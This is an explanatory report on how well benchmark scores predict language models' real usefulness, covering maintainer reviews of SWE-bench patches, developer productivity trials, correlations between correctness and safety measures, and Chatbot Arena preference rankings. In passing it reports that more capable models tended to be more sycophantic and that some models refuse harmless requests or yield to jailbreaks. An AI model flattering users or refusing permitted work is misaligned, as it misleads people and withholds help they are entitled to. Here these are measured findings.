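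For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models, the oldest of which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than a real one.

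Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection does not always mean that the code is bad. METR therefore mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. All the human-written changes pass the automated tests, so the test scores need no correction.

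METR's figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, a gap of 35 points. The correction, which divides 23 by 0.68, raises the second figure to 34% and reduces the gap to 24 points. METR says maintainers would refuse roughly half of the test-passing changes even after the correction, but the averages suggest closer to four in ten, or six in ten without the correction.

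The correction is uncertain. With only 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could easily be 13 points above or below 68%. By a rough calculation, that alone would put the gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. If this made them more likely to accept those changes, the 68% is too high and the gap is smaller than 24 points.

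Even so, inconsistent maintainers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. When METR relaxed the criterion to count changes that were at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were again about half their test scores. About 85% of the human changes met that criterion. The gap appeared in all three projects, though it ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it is impossible to tell whether the project or the person was strict.

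### Why maintainers rejected working code

The mildest reason for rejection was code quality, where the change worked but was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Other changes broke code elsewhere in the project, and some didn't fix the reported problem at all. Rejections of this last kind are failures of premise 1, because incorrect changes passed the tests.

Coding benchmarks are prone to this fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark of the same type. Experienced engineers judged that in 9.4% of its tasks, the most common problem was tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Other tests were too strict and failed working code. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in some way, and it has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark.

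The rejections for poor quality fit premise 3 better, since a maintainer needs more than correct behaviour from a change she will have to read and repair for years. The later Claude models in METR's study tended to fail in this milder way. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the acceptance rate barely rose, but many more changes passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Claude models.

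Feedback can also correct poor style. METR notes that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer whose change is rejected reads the comments and tries again. It does not claim that the models are incapable of satisfying maintainers, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the remaining problems. METR's figure of 24 points applies to first attempts submitted unread. A developer who works with the model might lose much less, or might lose as much in time spent on corrections.

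The newest model in the study dates from September 2025. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best of their time. The study therefore gives no basis for predicting whether the gap is wider or narrower for the models of late 2026.

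### Trials of developer productivity

In the first half of 2025, METR measured usefulness more directly by timing developers at work with and without AI. According to the summary reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

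METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but warn readers not to rely on them. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

The true saving is probably larger, because the trial missed some of the people and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to keep people who disliked the conditions. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's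 late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, supports the suspicion about tasks. It estimates a saving of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially.

These trials compare AI with no AI, but people reading benchmark scores usually want to know whether a higher-scoring model helps more than a lower-scoring one. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, which incidentally made it possible to study this question. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5 to remove changes that affected everyone.

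Access to the better model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also looked at five ordinary model upgrades, after which the merge rate fell by 0.9 points. Both changes were within the range of chance.

The result is less damning than the title suggests, because the Fable 5 users had already merged 92.7% of their pull requests before the model came out, which left the rate little room to rise. Developers merged 95% of their own changes in a sample of 2,019, mostly without anyone else's approval. A merge in this study therefore means that the developer considered the work finished, which is a much lower standard than a scikit-learn maintainer's review. Hua also checked measures with more room to change, such as merges within an hour and merges per week, and found no significant change in those either. But none of these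 measures would show that a developer had done the same work in fewer hours.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly hand over tasks that the older model can already do. A small METR experiment with a harder task is consistent with this. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a language-model training program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but the task had no maximum score that both groups could reach.

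Savings on one task can also disappear at later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang on developers with and without AI tools. The tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. App stores received more apps, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match. A model can thus be highly usable for writing code even if its users' customers notice very little change.

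### Whether the gap has narrowed

There seems to be no repeat of the Oxford trial or the maintainer study with the models of late 2026, so nobody knows how much either gap has changed. But newer evidence shows that people now accept more of what models produce. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, in which human evaluators compare a model's work on freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, with that of a paid professional. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8% and Opus 4.8 8.3%.

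Hua compared these two models. Fable 5 leads by 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro and completes nearly twice as many freelance projects, but it makes no detectable difference to how often developers merge their work. The most likely reason is the difficulty of the tasks, since an improvement is obvious on tasks the older model usually fails but barely noticeable on those it usually completes. A buyer who knows only the difference in scores can't tell which kind of task her own staff are doing.

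Results also vary within a single workplace. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on research tasks its staff had given to AI agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of the tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of the checks on training runs, but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks in one area.

Progress may be slowest on tasks where a program cannot check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Developers can train models in mathematics and coding by rewarding correct results, which is much harder to do for work that depends on judgement. If this difference in training is the cause, scores on checkable tasks could keep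 rising without much benefit to people who need models for work that depends on judgement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate can't show how far benchmark gains carry over to messier work.

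Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six of the newest models tasks from Epoch AI's day-to-day business. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index. One research organisation is a narrow sample, and an assistant can save an employee a lot of time without meeting that standard. But even the highest scores of late 2026 would have misled a manager who hoped to hand over such tasks completely.

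## Whether other qualities rise with correctness

The best defence of relying on a correctness score alone is that models that score higher tend to be better at everything else too. Developers improve models largely by training them on more text with more computing power, which helps with law, arithmetic and poetry. If such training also makes a model fairer, safer and more discreet, a correctness score is indirect evidence of all those qualities, and premise 4 holds without further tests.

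Researchers can check whether other qualities rise with correctness by scoring many models on all of them and calculating how the scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

### HELM's seven kinds of metric

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) made an early large-scale check in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions about stories or summarising news. They aimed to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency in each scenario, and did so for 98 of the 112 pairs of scenario and metric. Most of the other 14 pairs make no sense, such as the toxicity of a model's writing in a multiple-choice test. Earlier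 results were too patchy for such a comparison because the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of these scenarios.

Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated in every HELM scenario, which was the finding most favourable to correctness-only scores. But HELM measures robustness and fairness as accuracy on altered questions. To test robustness, the evaluators add typos or change capital letters. To test fairness, they change the dialect or the words that indicate someone's race or gender. Both scores depend on the version the model handles worst. A model that doesn't know the answer will rarely get every version right, so the three scores are almost bound to rise together. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics partly explains the correlation, although the result for fairness still surprised them because earlier studies had found trade-offs.

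A strong correlation can still have bad exceptions. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, with 72.6%. Its score fell to 38.9% when the evaluators perturbed the questions, a drop that a buyer could not have predicted from accuracy alone.

Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. If a well-calibrated model is 70% sure of each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them are right. Whether more accurate models are better calibrated can depend on the test, and a test's description may not indicate which result to expect. On OpenBookQA, a test of common sense and elementary science, more accurate models were better calibrated, with a correlation above 0.8. On HellaSwag, another test of common sense, they were worse calibrated, with an even stronger correlation.

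Some qualities got worse as others improved. Models that did better on fairness tended to show more gender bias, which HELM measures by how unevenly their writing mentions men and women. The most accurate models also reproduced the most copyrighted text word for word. Efficiency correlated only weakly with the other metrics, though within a family of models the larger ones were both more accurate and more expensive to run. These models are long obsolete, so the exact correlations matter less today than how much they varied with the task and the metric.

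### Safety benchmarks that track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety rises with general capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and put every benchmark on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 70% of the variation, so models that do better on one test of knowledge or reasoning tend to do better on the others. Ren and colleagues used each model's value on this combination as its capability score. They then correlated the capability scores with the models' results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher number means a safer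 model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Deciding alike for people of different groups | 0.33 |
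| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting tricks meant to extract harmful answers | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA resemble capability tests, and Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks do to some degree.

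Ren and colleagues consider it a fault in a safety benchmark if its scores rise with capability, because a developer can then raise them simply by building a larger model. A buyer could use a capability score to judge truthfulness and ethics as well, but only if the benchmarks measure what their names suggest. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong action, which does not show that the model would avoid one. In MACHIAVELLI, which tests how models behave in text adventure games, the correlation with capability was about −0.5. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability more than tests of behaviour do, but they warn against assuming this of any benchmark without measuring it.

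Measures of other qualities can partly measure correctness, as calibration shows. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but a common measure called the Brier score gives the second model a better score. This is because it includes a term for the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second (lower is better). Across chat models, good Brier scores had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the correlation was 0.20 for a measure without that term.

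The same thing happens within BBQ, a test of social bias. On questions that contain enough information to answer, the correlation with capability was 0.77. On ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, it was −0.37. With only 26 models, a correlation that weak is hard to distinguish from zero, but it doesn't support the idea that more capable models are less biased.

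### How much a correlation buys

A correlation of 0.8 sounds close to certainty. What a buyer wants to know, however, is how often the more correct of two models is also the better one in some other respect. If the two qualities are jointly normal, meaning that they follow the two-dimensional version of a bell curve, the share of pairs that both qualities rank the same way is

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

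where *r* is the correlation. To see why, pick two models at random and take the difference between them in each quality. After rescaling, these two differences describe an arrow on a flat surface that is equally likely to point in any direction. Each quality has its own axis, and the angle between the axes is arccos *r*, so strongly correlated qualities have axes that nearly coincide. The rankings disagree when the arrow points to the positive side of one axis and the negative side of the other. This happens in two wedges, each arccos *r* wide, out of a full circle of 2π. The share of disagreements is therefore arccos(*r*)/π, and subtracting it from 1 gives the formula.

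A coin toss would correctly rank half of all pairs of models on another quality. Ranking them by correctness gets 60% of pairs right if the correlation between correctness and that quality is 0.3, and 80% if it is 0.8. For sycophancy the correlation is −0.67, so the more capable model is the less sycophantic one in only about a quarter of pairs. These shares are approximate because real scores don't follow bell curves exactly.

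### Why the correlation shrinks among similar models

The formula assumes that the two models are chosen at random from all those the researchers tested. Ren and colleagues' models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Few people would have trouble choosing between those two. Buyers usually choose among a few models near the top, where correlations are weaker.

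Across a whole primary school, for example, children with bigger feet read better because they are older. Among the eight-year-olds, shoe size is almost unrelated to reading ability, because the age differences that produced the correlation are gone.

In language models, size seems to play the part of age. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis posted in February 2026, examines this with latent factor models, which psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from test results. In the simplest version, a model's score on a benchmark is

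$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *x* is the score of model *i* on benchmark *j*, *θ* is the model's hidden ability, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and *ε* is error. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, two benchmarks with *λ* values of 0.9 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers estimate the *λ* values and the abilities from the observed correlations. More complex versions include several abilities.

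This method works well for people because no single design setting determines most of their results. When the thesis applied it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores, it found one dominant factor that appeared to be little more than model size. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences several abilities and these abilities, plus error, produce the scores. In this model, the dominant factor disappears and the fit to the data is better relative to the model's complexity. It also predicts results on new benchmarks more accurately than a rival method that uses principal components and ignores measurement error. Similarly, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.965 between capability and the computing power used in training, for models without chat training.

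A standard formula gives the size of the loss when a buyer compares only similar models. Let *u* be the spread of correctness among the shortlisted models, as a fraction of its spread among all models. The correlation within the shortlist is then

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The table assumes that the shortlisted models differ in correctness a quarter as much as models in general do.

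| Correlation, all models | Pairs ranked the same way | Correlation, shortlist | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 0.61 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.14 | 55% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.08 | 52% |

Models on a shortlist differ much less in correctness than models across the whole market, but other causes of variation, such as the choice of training data, remain as large. A correctness score can therefore be a poor guide to the other qualities of shortlisted models even if it is a good guide across the market.

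### The trade-offs in aiXamine

More recently, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 models in *aiXamine*. They sorted the tests into nine groups, including code security, privacy, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) and resistance to jailbreaks. None of the groups measures general correctness. The closest is the hallucination group, which includes well-known sets of factual questions.

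Models that hallucinate less also tend to write more secure code, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two scores. But models that resist jailbreaks better tend to refuse more harmless requests, with a correlation of −0.39 between those scores. Privacy is almost unrelated to most of the other groups, with an average correlation of 0.13, ignoring the sign. At that correlation, picking the better of two models on one measure by their scores on the other would be right 54% of the time.

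A newer model can be better overall but worse at protecting private information. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o across the nine groups but 21.7 points lower on privacy. Privacy scores fell between successive generations in six of the seven model families that Deniz and colleagues compared, though in one by only 0.2 points. Grok's score rose slightly, so the decline is probably due to how developers train their models rather than an unavoidable effect of greater capability.

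Training can also break the link HELM found between accuracy and robustness. Developers often use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one's output. Deniz and colleagues report that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 cut one model's score for resisting misleadingly altered questions from 56.9 to 2.6, though the model kept much of its apparent capability. Greater capability can even make a model easier to mislead through its prompts, as happened with GPT-4.

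In the same data, correlations are weaker among the top models. Deniz and colleagues publish the scores of the 20 models with the best overall results. Calculated from those scores, the correlation between hallucination and code security is about 0.14, compared with 0.73 for all the models. For example, Claude 4.5 scored 17 points higher than OpenAI's open-weight GPT-120B on hallucination but 10 points lower on code security. With only 20 models, the true correlation could be as high as 0.55. Selecting models by overall score also lowers the correlation, because a model that is weak in one group needs to be strong in another to reach the top 20. Buyers who start from a leaderboard select models in the same way, so the same effect applies to their shortlists.

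Size matters less among these models too. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters added 14 points to the overall score, while going from 4 to 27 billion added only 3. Above that threshold, Deniz and colleagues attribute most of the differences in safety to the training that comes after the initial training on text. Developers make different choices at this stage, and readers can infer little about those choices from a correctness score.

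### Whether the parts of usability rise together

Researchers in human-computer interaction were debating a similar question about usability in ISO's narrow sense long before chatbots. Measuring effectiveness would be enough if people who reached their goals with a product also reached them quickly and enjoyed using it. Nielsen and Levy surveyed 57 studies and found some support for this, since users preferred the system they performed best with in about three quarters of cases. In 2000, however, Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk analysed an experiment and a selection of published studies, found no dependable correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, and advised researchers to measure all three.

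For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) requested the raw data behind 386 papers and received usable data from 73 studies. The correlation was 0.25 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.20 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.16 between effectiveness and satisfaction. These correlations are low, but 80 to 90% of the studies found a positive relationship.

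The correlation between errors and slowness depended heavily on the type of error. Slips during the task, such as clicking the wrong link, take time to correct and had a correlation of 0.44 with slowness. Errors in the finished work had a correlation of only 0.16. In the six studies that judged the quality of the result or asked an expert to assess it, effectiveness and efficiency were not significantly correlated. Work with language models resembles these last cases, since a user can produce a bad letter just as quickly as a good one. People were also poor judges of their own accuracy, much like the participants in the Oxford trial who liked a chatbot that had not helped them.

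Sauro and Lewis (2009), in *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics*, replied with data from 90 usability tests, mostly of business software. They found average correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 between task completion, time taken, number of errors and the user's satisfaction with the task. Their tasks, such as filing an expense report, were more alike than Hornbæk and Law's, and their measures were simpler. Satisfaction with the product as a whole had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.25 with completion, time and errors, perhaps because people were also thinking of the brand or their past experience with the product.

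Noam Tractinsky argued in *The Usability Construct* (2018) that researchers should replace usability with several better-defined concepts. James Lewis answered in *Is the Report of the Death of the Construct of Usability an Exaggeration?* that the industrial data fit a single concept with an objective and a subjective side. According to *Shaking the usability tree*, most commentators rejected Tractinsky's conclusion, but comparative studies have found the relationships among the three aspects of usability to be weak and unstable.

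Both sides' figures come from people using ordinary software, and they mainly show whether users who succeed are also fast and satisfied. They do not show whether the more effective of two products is also the more satisfying, so they apply only indirectly to choosing between language models. Even Sauro and Lewis's higher figures are too low for a measure of success to replace a measure of satisfaction, and a correctness score is a less direct indicator of satisfaction than a measure of success is.

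### Where correctness is a fair proxy

How good a proxy needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A buyer might be content if the more correct model is also better on the other quality in three pairs out of four. By the ranking formula, this requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between correctness and that quality. Avoiding common misconceptions, recognising moral problems and pleasing an LLM judge in conversation all meet this standard across a wide range of models. So does the security of code, if hallucination scores can stand in for correctness. Coping with typos and unfamiliar dialects probably does too, at least in ordinary cases, although the results for TNLG v2 show that this is worth checking. A model needs knowledge or skill to do well on any of these qualities.

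Correctness is a poor proxy for calibration, social bias, privacy and speed. At least among the models of 2024, those with higher correctness scores tended to be more sycophantic and to have more dangerous knowledge. Resistance to jailbreaks also tended to fall as capability rose, but the correlation was weak, and some developers have since improved resistance greatly. Several models score above 98 out of 100 on it in the aiXamine results. Any of these correlations can change when developers change their training methods, so a buyer should check that they were measured on recent models.

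For a shortlist of similar models, the same standard of three pairs in four is almost impossible to meet. If correctness varies a quarter as much within the shortlist as across the whole market, the correlation across all models would have to be about 0.97. Even the Brier score, which depends partly on accuracy, has a lower correlation than that. A tenants' advice office could reasonably use a housing-law score to rule out models that are far behind, since these are likely to be worse at most tasks that need knowledge. To choose between the two or three that remain, it would have to test the other qualities its clients need.

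## Naturalness and what people prefer to read

A tenant asks a chatbot for a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler. One draft uses four sentences to explain that the boiler in flat 4 has not worked since 3 November, point out that the lease makes the landlord responsible for repairs, ask him to send someone by the 17th, and give her phone number. Another draft contains the same facts, but it opens with a hope that the letter finds him in wonderful spirits, spreads the facts over six bold headings with emoji, and closes with a paragraph on what warmth means to a home. A fact-checker would find both drafts accurate, but the tenant could only send the short one.

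Text is natural if it is fluent, its tone and length suit the occasion, and a competent person might have written it for that reader. The long draft is not natural. The emoji, for example, would suit an invitation to a child's birthday party, but not this occasion.

Naturalness is easy to confuse with correctness, helpfulness and agreeableness. False text can sound as natural as correct text, which is sometimes stilted. Helpful text gets the user closer to her goal, so someone who smells gas needs an answer with the right emergency number, however clumsy or elegant the writing is. Agreeable text pleases its reader, often by praising her or taking her side. A tenant won't enjoy reading that she will probably lose her case, even if her adviser writes it in perfectly natural prose.

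Correctness benchmarks give little evidence of whether a model's text reads naturally or whether people prefer to read it. In *We need better LLM benchmarks*, Reiter counts ten benchmarks in HELM-Lite, a smaller relative of HELM. Seven test knowledge, two test mathematics and one tests translation. He considers it very dangerous to assume that a model that does well on such a suite will also summarise a doctor's consultations well.

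### Ratings, votes and automated judges

Evaluators can ask people to rate each text on a scale, as NIST did in its pilot when it asked users how humanlike the information seemed. Ratings can cover fluency, tone and length separately, and they can show whether a text is good enough to use. Their weakness is that standards vary between people and over time.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured such a change on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can vote for either answer, call a tie or declare both bad. In 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed in that time, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

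The rise also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again, and it persisted after the researchers allowed for the language and difficulty of the prompts. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024. People still agreed about which answer was better, but they accepted fewer answers.

Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. A company that surveys its users every year could therefore conclude that its chatbot has got worse when only their expectations have risen. The users' disappointment would still be real, and ISO's definition of satisfaction includes expectations.

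Asking people which of two answers they prefer avoids most of this drift, because they don't have to remember a standard. But the result is only relative, so the tenant may prefer one of two letters and still send neither.

An LLM judge can do either job much more cheaply than a panel of people, but it has biases that affect judgements of style in particular.

### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena started as a research project at Berkeley in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers and votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. By June 2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons because it is hard to get so many strangers to apply one grading scheme.

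Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every competitor a strength *ξ*. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

Leaderboards usually stretch these strengths onto the scale of chess ratings, by multiplying them by about 174 and adding a constant. With ratings *R*, the formula becomes

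$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

Suppose model A has a rating of 1500 and model B has 1400. The gap is 100 points, and 10^(−100/400) is 0.562, so the probability that A wins a vote is 1/(1 + 0.562), or 64%. B would win the other 36% of votes that pick a winner.

| Rating gap | Stronger model's expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
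| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula can also be used to compare models that haven't been compared directly. A's odds of beating B are 64 to 36, or about 1.78. If B has the same odds of beating a third model, C, then A's odds of beating C are (64/36)² ≈ 3.16, or a 76% chance.

To find the ratings, a program starts with a guess and adjusts it until the ratings make the actual votes as probable as possible. If A and B were the only models and A had won 64 of 100 votes, the best fit would be a gap of 100 points. With hundreds of models, no set of ratings fits every pair exactly, so the program finds the set that fits best overall. It gives less weight to each vote on pairs that the site shows often, so that those pairs don't dominate the result.

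Giving each model a single strength is a simplification, because how often one model beats another depends on the topic. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers to 30 prompts on each of several topics. GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b on 97% of prompts about programming games in Python, but on only 53% of those about film recommendations. An overall rating therefore averages over whatever visitors asked. The order at the very top is also fragile, since Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model comes first.

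### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

Critics of preference voting often object that people vote for style. The platform's own researchers tested this by estimating the effect of style along with the strength of each model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for length, headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula. With length alone, the odds of A winning become

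$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma\,\frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

where *L* is the length of an answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and *γ* is the effect of length. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The program estimates *γ* from all the votes together with the models' strengths, and the new strengths predict who would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

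After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had a far larger effect than formatting.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) also examined emoji and tone. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, about the rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Emoji made almost no difference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them, and an insult can be the natural response to that request.

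These figures come from observation rather than experiment. A worked explanation of a mathematics problem is usually longer and better than a bare answer, so adjusting for length may remove some of the credit for quality. Cheerful models may likewise be better in other ways, in which case the 64% would be a misleading measure of the effect of cheerfulness alone.

Arena argues that rewarding style is not wrong, because formatting and prose are part of communicating with people. Which ranking to use depends on the product. The style-adjusted ranking suits an office that puts the model's answers into its own letter template, since its clients will never see the headings. If clients will read the answers in a chat window, the unadjusted ranking is closer to their experience.

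### Voters, users and readers

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest models. In their early data, 77% of the conversations were in English, and conversations averaged only 1.3 turns. Arena's audience has since grown to more than ten million people a month. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has ranked models separately for eight groups of occupations, including law and medicine, since November 2025. But these rankings sort the prompts by subject and don't show who the voters are. A question about eviction may come from a worried tenant or from a programmer testing the model.

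Visitors also miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to check a sample of comparisons, using a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. The students agreed with the original voters in 73 to 83% of cases and with each other in 79 to 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to voters who overlooked factual errors or made other mistakes. The models were from 2023, and errors in newer models' answers may well be harder to spot.

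Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that collects comparisons during people's ordinary conversations in an app and adjusts for loading time. This is probably closer to everyday use, though Scale AI sells data and evaluations to AI developers. Even so, the person voting is often not the intended reader, as when a tenant votes on a letter meant for a landlord.

In June 2026 Arena added a ranking for AI agents based on signs of whether users are satisfied, such as whether they download the finished file, ask for another attempt or express disapproval. These signs also need interpretation. Until Arena changed the formula in September, its measure of how well a model responds to guidance counted only whether the model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Behaviour in the session still doesn't show whether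 the help worked afterwards, for example whether a boiler got repaired. Finding that out would take a trial that measures results.

### Private testing and the dispute over it

Before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it tested 27 versions anonymously on Chatbot Arena. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that such testing distorts the ranking, because a developer can try many versions and publish only the highest score. Several of them work at Cohere, which develops competing models. They also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

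LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. It also says that every developer may test several versions. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the best of many versions, but LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. Singh and colleagues' paper also reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive.

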